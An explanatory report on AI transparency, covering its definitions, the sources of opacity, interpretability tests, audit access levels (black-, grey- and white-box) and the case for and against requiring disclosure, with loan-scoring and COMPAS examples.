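# Levels of AI transparency, from full transparency to the black box, and what they mean for accountability and trust

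## What does it mean for an AI system to be transparent or opaque?

Transparency in AI is the degree to which a given audience receives relevant, honest information about a system in a form it can use, and opacity is the lack of transparency. In *Four Facets of AI Transparency* (2023), Larsson, Haresamudram and colleagues trace part of the present demand for transparency to campaigns against corruption in the late 1990s and early 2000s, which pressed governments and companies to be more open. The demand has grown as software has begun to help decide who gets a loan, a job or parole. Many writers now sort AI systems into levels, from full transparency through limited transparency to the black box, where outsiders can see only the inputs and outputs.

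People usually want transparency because they want someone to answer for a decision, need to know whether they can rely on the machine, or doubt that whoever uses it has the right to decide that way. These are questions of accountability, trust and legitimacy, and transparency often doesn't settle them.

### How a program reaches an output

Suppose a bank uses software to judge loan applications, and it refuses an applicant. If the software is a rule-based program, a programmer has written down the conditions for refusal, such as earning less than €20,000 a year or having missed two payments. The program checks the applicant's figures against each condition, so anyone who can read the code can find the line that led to the refusal.

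Nobody writes such conditions for a model learned from data. Developers collect records of past loans and how they ended, which are the training data. They then run a procedure that adjusts a set of numbers, the weights, until the model's predictions fit those records well. In the simplest case the finished model multiplies each fact *x* about a new applicant by its weight *w*, adds up the results and refuses the loan if the total exceeds a threshold *t*:

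$$w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n > t$$

Suppose each missed payment has a weight of 3, each €10,000 of income has a weight of −1, and the threshold is 0. An applicant with two missed payments and an income of €40,000 scores 6 − 4 = 2, which is above the threshold, so the bank rejects the application. A clerk could redo that sum on paper. A large neural network combines thousands of such units or far more, each working on the outputs of others, and redoing the sums at that size no longer explains much.

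Both kinds of system can keep logs. As the software runs, it records what figures came in and when, which version of the model handled them, and what came out.

### Three meanings of one word

Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) write in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway* that there is "little agreement about what transparency means, for whom, and in what contexts". The term is used in at least three senses, and a bank could be transparent in one sense but not in the others.

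One meaning of transparency is disclosure. The international standard *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (ISO/IEC, 2025) defines a system as transparent when stakeholders receive relevant information about it, such as its features, limitations, data and design choices. A bank that sends an applicant forty pages of technical documentation about its AI system largely meets this definition.

Other writers require understanding. The philosopher Michael Wheeler, quoted by Andrada, Clowes and Smart in *Varieties of Transparency*, describes a usage in which a technology is transparent if a particular group of users can understand exactly how it works. The forty pages may fail this test completely. If so, they offer only what David Heald, a scholar of public-sector accounting, calls nominal transparency. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) adopts his distinction between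 nominal transparency, where information is only available, and effective transparency, where people can understand and use it.

The third meaning requires much less, only that people know they are dealing with an AI system. A bank could meet this requirement with one sentence in the refusal letter. The European Commission's expert group on AI asked for this disclosure in 2019, alongside traceability and explanations suited to the audience, but Andrada and colleagues complain that it never defined transparency itself. The EU AI Act, the Union's main law on AI, combines the same elements. *Complying with the EU AI Act* (2025) paraphrases the Act as saying that transparency means appropriate traceability and explainability, and includes making people aware that they are interacting with an AI system.

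What people mean by transparency depends partly on their job. Smith and colleagues surveyed 400 people: 250 ordinary users of generative AI, 94 people who build it and 56 who work on policy. Asked what matters most when they use AI tools, builders chose understanding how the tool works more often than users did, and policymakers were the most likely to choose knowing that an output came from AI. Accuracy and the protection of personal data still ranked highest in all three groups.

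Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparency as Answerability*, deliberately leave understanding out of their definition. For them, a system is transparent to a person in a given role to the degree that its structure can answer that role's legitimate questions. An applicant may ask why the bank refused, and an auditor may ask whether it treats all applicants alike. They leave understanding out because an answer has to exist before anyone can explain it well. If the system never recorded or used the information in question, any explanation will be an approximation at best. They are right that the answer has to come first, but an applicant also needs to be able to follow it. The definition at the head of this section therefore includes both honest, relevant information and a form that the audience can use. The engineers' association IEEE also includes honesty in its definition.

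Transparency therefore comes in degrees and always depends on the audience. The same model can be transparent to the engineer who maintains it and opaque to the applicant, so we can't say whether a system is transparent without saying to whom. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, notes that writers switch between using the word for a property of the system and for the situation of the person trying to understand it.

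"Transparent" also has a nearly opposite meaning, which causes confusion. Philosophers of technology and many computer scientists call a tool transparent when its user no longer notices it, as when a practised driver uses a navigation screen while attending to the road. Andrada and colleagues describe Facebook's feed-ranking algorithm as close to invisible in use, so it is highly transparent in this sense even though its mechanisms are hidden. Debates about accountability concern seeing into a system, and the rest of this report uses the word only in that sense.

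### Where opacity comes from

*How the Machine "Thinks"*, an often-cited 2016 paper by the sociologist Jenna Burrell, distinguishes three sources of opacity in machine learning.

One source of opacity is deliberate secrecy by companies or states. Smith and colleagues report that many developers of large AI models still do not reveal basic facts such as a model's size and architecture. Developers have this information and could publish it, but their motives for withholding it include competitive advantage, intellectual property and fear of lawsuits, for instance over copyright. They also cite safety and security.

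Another source of opacity is the audience's lack of technical skill. Burrell was mainly concerned with the ability to read code, but the problem extends to documents written in plain prose. In the survey by Smith and colleagues, 29% of ordinary users had heard of or used system cards, which describe how a system works, how it was tested and what its limits are, compared with 73% of builders. Not having heard of a document is different from being unable to read it, but users who knew about system cards also found them less useful than builders did (69 against 80 on a scale of 100). Similarly, 66% of users said that privacy information was available in the tools they used, compared with 80% of builders. The researchers attributed this difference to builders knowing where to look and how to read what they find.

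The scale and complexity of learned models also make them opaque, even to people who have both access and skill. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider can keep only about 100 of the 600 million particle collisions that their detectors register each second. *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (Creel, 2020) describes their plans to let deep neural networks do the sorting. The networks are faster than the older software, but nobody can reconstruct why they kept one collision and discarded another. Some physicists called the change "a nightmare". Burrell attributes this kind of opacity to a mismatch between models, which optimise over a huge number of dimensions at once, and people, who reason with a few meaningful factors at a time.

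It is important to identify the source of opacity because a remedy for one source does not work for the others. A court can end the secrecy by ordering the bank to publish its model, but this does not help an applicant who cannot read it. Teaching her statistics will not help if even the bank's own engineers do not understand the model. Larsson and colleagues also worry that calls for "AI literacy" can shift the work of scrutiny from companies and authorities onto individuals, who must then inform themselves, grasp the consequences and act.

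### Knowing the rule, the code and the run

Creel focuses on what even a system's expert makers and users may not know, leaving aside secrecy and lack of skill. She defines functional transparency as knowledge of the algorithm, meaning the high-level rules by which the system turns an input into an output. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm, which takes more than being able to read each line. Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it actually ran on one occasion, with particular hardware and data.

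Creel argues that a person can have any one of these kinds of transparency without the others. She relies on examples to argue against earlier philosophers, who expected one kind to bring another with it.

Someone can know an algorithm without knowing the code that implements it, because programmers can write the same algorithm in many ways and make different mistakes in each. Cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey computed the same model with two standard software packages and compared the results. They found coding errors that their field had not known about, even though everyone involved was familiar with the model.

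Knowing every detail of a system doesn't guarantee understanding it either. Given the weights and an input image, one could in principle trace the response of every unit in a fairly small neural network, layer by layer, to the final classification, and still not know why the network got the image right or how much each unit contributed. Machine learning also involves two algorithms, the procedure that does the learning and the decision rule it produces. A bank's engineers can know the learning procedure thoroughly and still be unable to state the decision rule. Programs written by hand can become opaque too. Climate models accumulate so many local patches over the years, added because they work and not for any theoretical reason, that the overall algorithm can no longer be made out.

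Neither the algorithm nor the code shows what happened in a given run. In one of Creel's examples, cosmic rays flip bits in the electronics of balloon-borne telescopes and corrupt their data, which reading the program would not reveal. Creel's other example is more like the bank case. Software that scores defendants for their risk of reoffending often uses their number of prior arrests. Where the police are more likely to arrest members of one racial group for the same conduct, the arrest data are biased, and one has to know how the data were produced to see this.

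The least convincing case is run transparency without the other two kinds. Creel's example is a Google project that had an image-recognition network generate pictures of the objects it had learned to recognize. Its dumbbells had arms attached, evidently because the training photographs showed people lifting them. She counts this as run transparency because it exposed a feature of the training data. But the pictures also exposed part of the rule the network had learned, so they could equally count as functional transparency. The three kinds may therefore be less separable than she claims. Cases where another kind is present without the rest are well documented, though, and those are the ones that matter to someone with a complaint. If a clerk dropped a digit from the applicant's income, the bank's published code and weights would look sound, and only a log of that run would show the mistake.

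(The labels vary between papers. Brännström and colleagues also speak of "structural" answerability, and by their own account often mean something nearer to Creel's functional kind.)

### Accountability, trust and legitimacy

People often use "accountability" as loose praise for decent, responsible conduct. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, the political scientist Mark Bovens calls this accountability as a virtue and distinguishes it from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement that either exists or does not. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007) defines the mechanism as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, must explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which may be a court, a parliament, an auditor or a superior, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

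Bovens chose "consequences" over "sanctions" because many ombudsmen get people redress without any formal power to punish, and a definition based on sanctions would wrongly exclude them. The consequences need only be possible, but without that possibility the actor is merely providing information.

Transparency alone therefore does not guarantee accountability. It gives a forum information to work with, but it does not ensure that a forum exists. If the bank publishes its whole model online but no regulator, court or ombudsman will hear the applicant's complaint, she can see everything and the bank still owes her no reply. By contrast, the bank is accountable even for a black-box model if an ombudsman can summon it, demand a justification and recommend compensation that it would find hard to withhold, though the ombudsman may have little information to judge by. In both cases the actor is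 the bank, because software cannot owe anyone a justification. The bank cannot meet its own duty to give one by saying that "the computer decided".

Philosophers tie trust to vulnerability, since trusting means accepting the risk that the other party will let you down. Many also follow Annette Baier, who argued in 1986 that trust differs from mere reliance because a failure of trust can leave us feeling betrayed rather than just disappointed. Kearns (2022), in *Contextual Trust*, reviews this literature and criticizes research on explainable AI for valuing trust without defining it. On Baier's strict view, hardly anyone trusts a loan model, since few people would feel betrayed by a formula. Trust in AI is better defined more loosely, as a person's willingness to rely on a system despite the risk.

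A system is trustworthy if it deserves the reliance people place on it. A loan officer may follow a model's every recommendation because it has a polished interface, even though it gets one applicant in five wrong. A refused applicant may distrust a model that is accurate and fair. More trust is good only when the system deserves it, and it is not obvious that disclosure helps people tell whether it does. Andrada and colleagues mention that the philosopher Onora O'Neill has questioned how far transparency helps people judge trustworthiness in practice.

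Legitimacy concerns the decision-maker's standing, which matters most when the decision-maker is a public body, so suppose the lender is a state loan fund. Normative legitimacy is whether the fund has the right to decide as it does. This depends on whether the law authorises it, whether its criteria are defensible, and whether applicants can appeal. Perceived legitimacy is whether the public believes the fund has this right. A popular fund might have perceived legitimacy but lack normative legitimacy because it scores people by postcode with no legal basis. Another fund might follow the law, give reasons and hear appeals, yet most citizens might still see it as a machine that has no right to judge them. Researchers can measure perceived legitimacy with a survey, but the results won't show whether the fund was entitled to refuse a loan.

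## What separates full transparency, limited transparency and a black box?

A system is fully transparent to an audience that can access and follow its whole decision logic. Its transparency is limited if the audience gets only part of the information, such as reasons, summaries, logs or test results. It is a black box if the audience can know only its inputs and outputs. The level therefore depends on the audience, and *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) notes that a black box to end-users may be a glass box to developers.

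### One refusal at three levels

Consider a lender that estimates the risk of default from two facts about an applicant. One is her debt ratio, the share of her income that goes to paying debts, and the other is the number of payments she has missed. The lender's software first computes a score, *z*:

$$z = -3 + 0.04 \times (\text{debt ratio in percent}) + 0.8 \times (\text{missed payments})$$

It then converts the score into a risk between 0 and 1, and the lender refuses anyone whose risk is above 0.30:

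$$\text{default risk} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

This is a logistic regression, one of the simplest models that developers train on data. Training sets the three numbers −3, 0.04 and 0.8. Real lenders use models of this type. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) reports that the American credit-scoring company FICO trains credit models with logistic regression and gives interpretability as a reason.

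An applicant with a debt ratio of 40% and one missed payment has a score of −3 + 1.6 + 0.8 = −0.6. Her risk is 0.35, so the lender refuses her.

If the system is a black box to a loan applicant, she learns only that the lender refused her. She knows what she wrote on the form, but she can't tell which of her figures counted against her or how close she came to approval.

With limited transparency, the letter might add, "You would have been approved without the missed payment." This is true, since her risk would then have been 0.20. But the lender chose which true statement to give her, and she cannot undo a missed payment. The lender would also have approved her, at a risk of 0.29, even with the missed payment if she had had a debt ratio of 33%, which she might be able to change before she applies again.

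With full transparency she has the formula and can work all of this out herself if she is comfortable with exponents. If she isn't, the lender can restate the rule. A risk of 0.30 corresponds to a score of about −0.85, and one missed payment adds as much to the score as 20 points of debt ratio. So the lender is in effect adding 20 to the debt ratio for every missed payment and refusing anyone whose total is above 53.8. Her total is 60. The restated rule no longer gives an estimate of her risk, but it always leads to the same decision. Full transparency requires that applicants be able to follow the logic, so for many of them only the restated rule would count.

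Even with the formula, an applicant can't tell why a missed payment weighs as much as 20 points of debt. That depends on the training data and how the lender collected it, which are not part of the decision logic. If she suspects that the records are biased, she would need this information too, and "full" transparency doesn't include it.

### A shorthand without an official definition

No major standard or law appears to use exactly these three labels. The levels in the ISO/IEC taxonomy are kinds of information, covering a system's context, the system as a whole, the model inside it and the datasets. An organisation can use the taxonomy as a checklist of what to disclose, but it has no scale for rating the result as full or limited. Under the standard, some disclosures are inappropriate, such as publishing proprietary source code.

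IEEE 7001-2021, a standard for autonomous systems such as driverless cars, has a transparency scale. The IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* describes five levels for each group of stakeholders, from minimally acceptable to stringent. The groups include users, accident investigators and the general public, so a car could rate high for investigators but low for its passengers.

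The EU AI Act sorts systems mainly by what people use them for and how risky that use is. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to grading transparency. It calls on signatory companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access to their models but does not define "appropriate". Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels of access to fill this gap and note that there is no common framework for describing evaluators' access.

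Researchers don't agree on a set of labels either. Doran, Schulz and Besold's *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?* (2017) also has three categories, but they are opaque, interpretable and comprehensible systems. Users can mathematically analyse the mechanism of an interpretable system, while a comprehensible system outputs symbols, such as words, that users can build their own explanation from. The published loan formula would be interpretable. A system that printed "missed payment" next to each refusal might be comprehensible, even if nobody could analyse its mechanism. Neither category is simply a weaker version of the other, so they don't correspond to full and limited transparency.

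The three labels are a common shorthand that combines two separate properties. Intelligibility is whether a person with full access could follow the system's logic, and access is what a particular person is allowed to see. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, makes the same distinction when she writes that a black box can be either a function too complicated for any human to comprehend or a proprietary one. Of the sources of opacity that Burrell described, complexity limits intelligibility and secrecy limits access. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) builds on Rudin's distinction and argues that understanding lies on a continuous spectrum, so dividing systems into black boxes and the rest is too crude.

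### Could anyone follow the logic?

Lipton offers three tests for a model. He calls them kinds of transparency, but they all concern intelligibility.

The strictest standard, simulatability, requires that a person be able to take the input and the model's numbers and work through every calculation in reasonable time. The loan formula meets it easily. Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, but argues that human capacity is so limited that the ambiguity might span only several orders of magnitude. A neural network with billions of weights is well outside even that wide range.

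Decomposability requires that each input, number and calculation has an intuitive meaning. The loan formula passes this test too, since 0.8 is what each missed payment adds to the score. But Lipton warns against reading too much into such numbers. In a model of flu risk, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk depending on whether the model also includes signs of old age, infancy or a weak immune system. The lender's 0.8 could likewise change if the model also included income. It describes how this formula treats a missed payment, which may differ from how much missing a payment really raises the risk.

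The third test, algorithmic transparency, applies to the procedure that trains the model. For linear models, one can prove that training will reach a unique solution, even on new data. Lipton wrote in 2016 that the methods for training deep neural networks were powerful but lacked this guarantee. The guarantee matters to a lender that retrains its model every month, but it is of little use to the applicant, who wants to know what rule the lender applied to her.

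*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats the three tests as nested levels of intelligibility, so that a simulatable model is always decomposable and algorithmically transparent as well. Lipton's definitions don't imply this nesting. Suppose the lender published its formula with the two inputs labelled only A and B. A clerk could do the sum in a minute, so the model would be simulatable, but nobody outside the company could say what the inputs meant, so it wouldn't be decomposable.

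Lipton also argues, contrary to a common assumption, that a model's type does not determine whether it is intelligible. A linear model with a huge number of inputs, an unwieldy list of rules or a very deep decision tree may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Human beings fail all three tests, because nobody can trace the calculations in a brain. People explain their decisions post hoc, and their explanations can be informative without showing how the decisions came about.

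### Five classes of system

Lipton's tests apply to one model at a time. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026), written for researchers who study government, sorts systems into five broad classes. It separates classes only where a technical difference changes what people can do, such as whether an auditor can inspect the logic or a citizen can contest a decision. It puts neural networks and random forests, which combine many decision trees, in the same class because the difference between them is unlikely to have such an effect.

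In hand-coded systems, programmers write the decision rules. One example is ACCESS, which Florida uses to determine who is eligible for public benefits. When systems like it failed, it was usually because someone had coded a rule incorrectly or the software distorted the policy. A system is no longer hand-coded once its rules begin to come from data.

It then becomes a glass-box system, as long as experts can still inspect what it has learned. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, in Pennsylvania, gives families a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. It is a logistic regression trained on past child-welfare records, and auditors can see from its weights which facts raise the score. The loan formula is also a glass-box system.

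A system is a black box when even experts cannot meaningfully inspect the logic it has learned. Amazon built a tool to screen job applicants and trained it on ten years of résumés. The tool marked down applications that mentioned women's colleges or women's sports, and the company scrapped it. No single rule contained the bias, so an auditor would have had to look for it in the tool's behaviour.

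Amazon trained that model for one job. Developers first train a general-purpose model on a broad task, such as predicting the next word of a text, and then they or others adapt it to particular uses. New York City's MyCity chatbot, which ran on outside companies' models and advised business owners about regulations, wrongly told employers they could take a cut of their workers' tips.

General-purpose systems mostly react to what a user gives them. A system becomes agentic when it acts on its own initiative and interacts with its surroundings over several steps. Rystrøm and colleagues offer only an early example from government, Estonia's Bürokratt. It began as a hand-coded chatbot, and its developers are adding a language model so it can search across the state's databases to answer complex questions.

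Of the boundaries between the five classes, only the one between glass-box and black-box systems depends on whether experts can follow the logic, and Rystrøm and colleagues admit that it lies somewhere on a spectrum. General-purpose systems are a subset of the black-box class, and agentic systems are usually a subset of general-purpose ones. Amazon's tool and MyCity differ largely in access. Amazon had its own training data and could examine them, whereas a city that builds on another company's model often cannot see how that company trained it. So even a typology of systems, as opposed to audiences, combines the questions of intelligibility and access.

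The typology is still useful, because people easily apply conclusions about one class of system to another. Rystrøm and colleagues examined 91 prominent papers on AI in government and found that 31% motivated their work with a different type of system from the one they studied, and 41% drew broader conclusions than the system they studied could support. For instance, a paper might open with the dangers of inscrutable risk scores and then examine a rule-based benefits calculator.

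### When readable rules defeat the reader

Rystrøm and colleagues point out that even a hand-coded system can be too complex for people to understand if it has thousands of intersecting rules, and so can a regression with thousands of variables.

Rules are hard to follow mostly because they interact. Suppose the lender replaces its formula with 3,000 rules. One refuses applicants who have missed a payment, another exempts those who have recently changed banks, and a third cancels the exemption for the self-employed. Anyone can read each rule, but to predict what will happen to a particular applicant, the reader has to find every rule that bears on her case and work out which ones take priority. Even twenty yes-or-no facts about an applicant can occur in more than a million combinations (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). Rudin cites research suggesting that people can handle seven items at once, give or take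 two.

People may still be able to follow a single case. Lipton notes that a decision tree can be very large while the path through it stays short. A balanced tree with 1,024 possible endings needs only ten yes-or-no checks for each applicant. The lender could print those ten checks in the refusal letter, and the applicant would see exactly how the tree reached its decision, even if nobody at the company could understand the whole tree. This wouldn't help an auditor determine whether the tree as a whole was harder on women.

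The effects of a clear rule can still be unclear. Rystrøm and colleagues imagine a rule that denies benefits to anyone who has been unemployed for more than six months. Everyone can understand it, but it may discriminate against women on maternity leave. Finding this out requires knowing how the agency records maternity leave and who the applicants are, and neither is in the code.

### What is this person allowed to see?

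Terms such as white-box and black-box access come from software testing and security and describe what a person can inspect, whatever the type of system. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) defines them for people who investigate an AI system after something has gone wrong. An investigator with white-box access has the model's weights, its training data and details of how its developers trained it. With grey-box access, she has records of the system in use, such as logs, prompts and settings, but no weights or training data. With black-box access, she has only the inputs, the outputs and whatever else she can observe from outside.

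Dehghantanha and Homayoun's running example is a financial firm that uses another company's AI assistant, which starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The company that made the model has white-box access, the firm has grey-box access, and a regulator who arrives afterwards has black-box access. All three are investigating the same system, but they can reach different evidence and so can prove different things. The two researchers therefore treat the type of system as secondary.

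*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) classifies access differently. It uses "grey-box" for a partial view of the model's inner workings, and puts documents, code and training data into a separate category called "outside-the-box" access.

| Access | Dehghantanha and Homayoun | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs, outputs and behaviour visible from outside | Inputs of the auditor's choice, and the outputs |
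| Grey-box | Logs, prompts, settings and records of the system's actions | Some internal information, such as the activity of certain neurons or the probabilities behind an output |
| White-box | Weights, training data and details of training | Weights and all internal activity, with the ability to train the model further |
| Outside-the-box | No such category | Source code, documentation, training data, deployment details and the developer's own test results |

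An investigator who has only a firm's chat logs has grey-box access by one definition but not by the other. The training data cause the most confusion. Dehghantanha and Homayoun include them in white-box access, but Casper and colleagues do not. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes a middle course, including the source code and training procedure in white-box access but typically not the data. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses the same four categories as Casper and colleagues but moves the ability to further train the model from white-box to outside-the-box access. If a company says it gave auditors white-box access, it is worth asking what they received.

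Access doesn't always increase in neat steps. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, white-box access includes everything in grey-box access, which includes everything in black-box access, but outside-the-box access is separate. An auditor could have the weights without any documents about how the developers trained the model, or all the documents without the weights. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call their three categories a coarse shorthand because in practice an investigator may have logs but not prompts, or weights but not training data.

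Charnock and colleagues distinguish between evaluators' access to the model, the information they get about it, and the time they have, which ranges from less than a week before release to more than 20 working days. But their three overall levels combine model access with information. The lowest pairs black-box access with minimal information, and the highest pairs white-box access with comprehensive information, so an evaluator who received the weights and almost no documents would not fit any level.

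Limited transparency covers everything between full transparency and a black box. The applicant who got one sentence about her missed payment has it, and so does an auditor with a year of the lender's logs. The upper end is what Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access, where an auditor can run any analysis on the model through an interface but cannot copy its weights. Because the range is so wide, the term "limited" means little without a description of what the person received.

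### Two systems that the ladder misplaces

Placing the three levels on a single scale works well enough for systems that are both intelligible and accessible, such as a published formula, or neither, such as a secret neural network. It fails for systems that have only one of these properties.

| | The public can see the whole decision logic | The public can see only inputs and outputs |
|---|---|---|
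| **A person could follow it** | Published loan formula: full transparency | Secret loan formula: black box |
| **Nobody could follow it** | Published neural network: no label fits | Secret neural network: black box |

If the lender keeps its loan formula as a trade secret and tells applicants only whether they were approved, the formula is a black box, on the same step of the ladder as a secret neural network. But the lender could make the formula fully transparent by publishing one line of arithmetic, while nothing it published would make the network fully transparent.

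An outsider might even recover the formula without the lender's help. If the system returned risk figures, someone who guessed that it was a logistic regression on these two facts could work out all three numbers from three well-chosen test applications. An outsider who saw only approvals and refusals could still find the cut-offs, which are a debt ratio of just under 54% with no missed payments, 34% with one and 14% with two. Casper and colleagues explain that this doesn't work for AI systems in general, because there are too many possible inputs for anyone to fully understand a system from its inputs and outputs alone.

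COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, shows how much secrecy alone can hide. Rudin reports that a model with three simple rules, based only on age and the number of past crimes, predicts reoffending just as accurately. COMPAS itself may still be complex, since it uses more than 130 factors and Rudin thinks it is probably not a simple weighted sum. But she also notes that it ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and that many judges may not know this. They could learn it from a list of the model's inputs, without understanding how the model works.

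The opposite case is a lender that uses a large neural network and publishes all its weights. Anyone with the skill and equipment can download and run it, but nobody can follow how it gets from an application to a refusal. The network belongs to the black-box class of Rystrøm and colleagues, yet everyone has white-box access to it by the definition of Casper and colleagues. No level of the ladder fits it well. Full transparency requires that people can follow the system, and a black box in the ladder's sense confines the public to inputs and outputs. Limited transparency is for audiences that get only part of the logic, whereas here they have all of it but can't make sense of it.

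Publishing the weights would still let the refused applicant, or someone helping her, run the network again without the missed payment and see whether it approved her. The answer would be exact because it would come from the model itself. A lender can therefore truthfully write "you would have been approved without the missed payment" even if its own engineers don't understand the system.

Broader claims about how the network reasons are less secure, because they often come from a second, simpler model that imitates the original. Rudin points out that an imitation that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and that even a good one may rely on different facts. She cites the news organisation ProPublica, which fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin thinks COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlation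 with age and criminal history.

A ladder of transparency also requires that any two systems can be ranked. The secret formula is easier to understand than the published network, but the public has more access to the network, so neither is more transparent overall. A researcher who wants to test for discrimination with thousands of invented applicants would be better off with the published network, while a court that can order the lender to hand over its model would be better off with the secret formula, because the judge could read it.

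## Why use levels instead of demanding full transparency everywhere?

Some systems don't fit any of the levels, so a regulator could instead require full transparency from everyone. Every organisation would then have to publish the logic of its systems, and none could use a system whose logic people can't follow. A lender with a simple formula could comply easily, but a lender with a large neural network would have to stop using it.

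People who prefer levels argue that publishing information about an AI system can do harm and that giving up opaque models can reduce accuracy. Both arguments are sometimes right, but they are also convenient for organisations with something to hide, so the case for levels depends on who checks these claims.

### What disclosure can cost

Paul de Laat, in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data*, starts from the position that everything should be public, then gives reasons to override it. The first is privacy, since a lender that published its training data would expose its past customers' debts and missed payments. Privacy is a good reason to withhold the records but a poor reason to withhold the formula, which contains no personal details. A large neural network is less safe to publish because it can memorise pieces of its training data. De Laat also worries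 about stigma. If a formula counted a certain district against applicants, publishing it would tell everyone that the lender considers the people there a bad risk. He would show such models only to oversight bodies, though the residents might well prefer to know how the formula treats their district.

His other worry is that applicants will game the system. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, think this danger is much narrower than organisations suggest. The two law professors define gaming as making oneself look more eligible than one is, and they argue that a disclosure seriously increases it only under four conditions:

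- The system relies on an imperfect stand-in, or proxy, for what the decision-maker really wants to know.
- Applicants can change the characteristic that the disclosure concerns.
- Changing it costs them little enough to be worthwhile.
- The change improves their result without improving their true eligibility.

The loan formula uses debt ratio and missed payments as proxies for whether someone will repay. An applicant can't erase a missed payment, so knowing its weight doesn't help her game the formula. She can lower her debt ratio, but if she does so by paying off debts, she is probably a safer borrower. She is gaming the formula only if she does something like moving a debt into her brother's name for a month.

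Rudin argues that if people can game a system, its designers probably built it badly. Cofone and Strandburg mostly agree. A charity that wants committed staff could favour applicants who have volunteered for ten hours, which is easy to fake, or for ten hours a week over five years, which hardly anyone would do just to get the job. But even an accurate proxy can stop working once people learn about it. If only gang members use a certain hideout, police can identify them by watching the door, until the gang finds out and moves. Cofone and Strandburg also accept that a secret, gameable system is sometimes the best that society can realistically do.

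Companies also say competitors would copy what they disclose. Secrecy can encourage innovation by giving developers time to earn back their investment, but Cofone and Strandburg find this argument weak for many decision systems. When a government builds its own system or buys a custom-made one, the public has already paid for the development. Ordinary trade secrets also tend to be short-lived, because competitors can buy the product and take it apart. They can't do this with a loan model, whose decisions are spread across thousands of applicants, so the secret may last far longer than the developer needs to earn back its investment.

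*Accountable Artificial Intelligence* points out that companies also keep simple systems secret. Rudin sees a commercial motive with COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending. Its maker can charge for it, but nobody has an obvious way to profit from the three public rules that match its accuracy. In New York City, school officials have cited trade secrecy and the risk of gaming as reasons not to tell parents how the admissions lottery works.

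Security is a better reason for delaying disclosure than for permanent secrecy. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military code system should remain secure even if the enemy gets hold of it. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, concede that hiding a design can make an attack harder. Relying on secrecy is still a mistake, because a flaw exists whether or not anyone publishes it. Security researchers therefore usually report a flaw privately to the developer, allow time for a fix and then publish, so the level of transparency depends on time as well as audience. The comparison with security flaws works less well for a model's weights, because a company can't recall the copies once it has published them.

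### What should a regulator ask for?

Even if disclosure had no drawbacks, some systems would need it more than others. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) observes that the field grew up around low-stakes tasks such as reading handwriting and choosing online advertisements, whereas in a high-stakes decision even one error may be unacceptable. During the California wildfires of 2018, Google replaced the US Environmental Protection Agency's air-quality index with a company's proprietary model. Rudin reports that the model rated the air as good when other models showed it was dangerous and people were finding ash on their cars. Similar secrecy about an advertising model would not have endangered anyone's health. Corrêa and Mönig (2024), in *Catalog of General Ethical Requirements for AI Certification*, likewise want requirements to depend on the application, the risk and the people affected.

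A rule that systems must be "transparent" doesn't specify what a lender has to disclose. Cofone and Strandburg list many items, including the sources of the training data, the inputs, the weights, the code and the outcome the model predicts. A regulator has to decide who should receive each item, when, and on what legal grounds. For example, it might require the lender to publish its data sources but show its code only to an auditor.

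This argument supports detailed lists more than it supports three levels. The levels help a regulator only if they specify what is disclosed and to whom.

### Does seeing a system make it possible to govern it?

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford's *Seeing without knowing* disputes the assumption behind any scale of transparency levels, that seeing more of a system gives people more control over it. The paper sets out ten limits of transparency as an ideal, some of which concern understanding. For example, Google's photo software once mislabelled pictures of Black people in an offensive way, and engineers with complete access to the system could not say precisely where the problem arose. Disclosure can also hinder understanding, as when an organisation answers a request for records by printing hundreds of reams of paper.

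Understanding a system doesn't guarantee control over it either. Exposure works by shaming people or by giving someone with power a reason to act, and Ananny and Crawford say data brokers have so far withstood it. Like Larsson and colleagues, they also worry that too much of the work falls on individuals.

Ananny and Crawford prefer to examine the whole system, including the people and institutions around the code. The published loan formula wouldn't show that branch staff discourage some people from applying, or that a manager overrules refusals for friends. It might also be out of date within a month if the lender keeps retraining the model.

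If the levels only describe what information an audience has, this objection limits what people can infer from them. It would be a reason to abandon the levels only if they were supposed to measure accountability. An ombudsman who wants to question the lender still needs some information to start from. Ananny and Crawford also reject the choice between complete secrecy and total openness. They contrast WikiLeaks, which released a whole database of Afghan war logs with only some redactions, with Edward Snowden, who let trusted journalists decide which surveillance documents to publish. That contrast supports having degrees of disclosure, but it gives no reason to assume that a higher level is always better.

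### Does a middle level excuse avoidable opacity?

Rudin's objection is harder to answer. If courts and banks may use a black box as long as they supply some explanation, companies have little reason to build models that people can understand. She wants high-stakes decisions to be made with interpretable models, and she calls it a myth that such models are necessarily less accurate.

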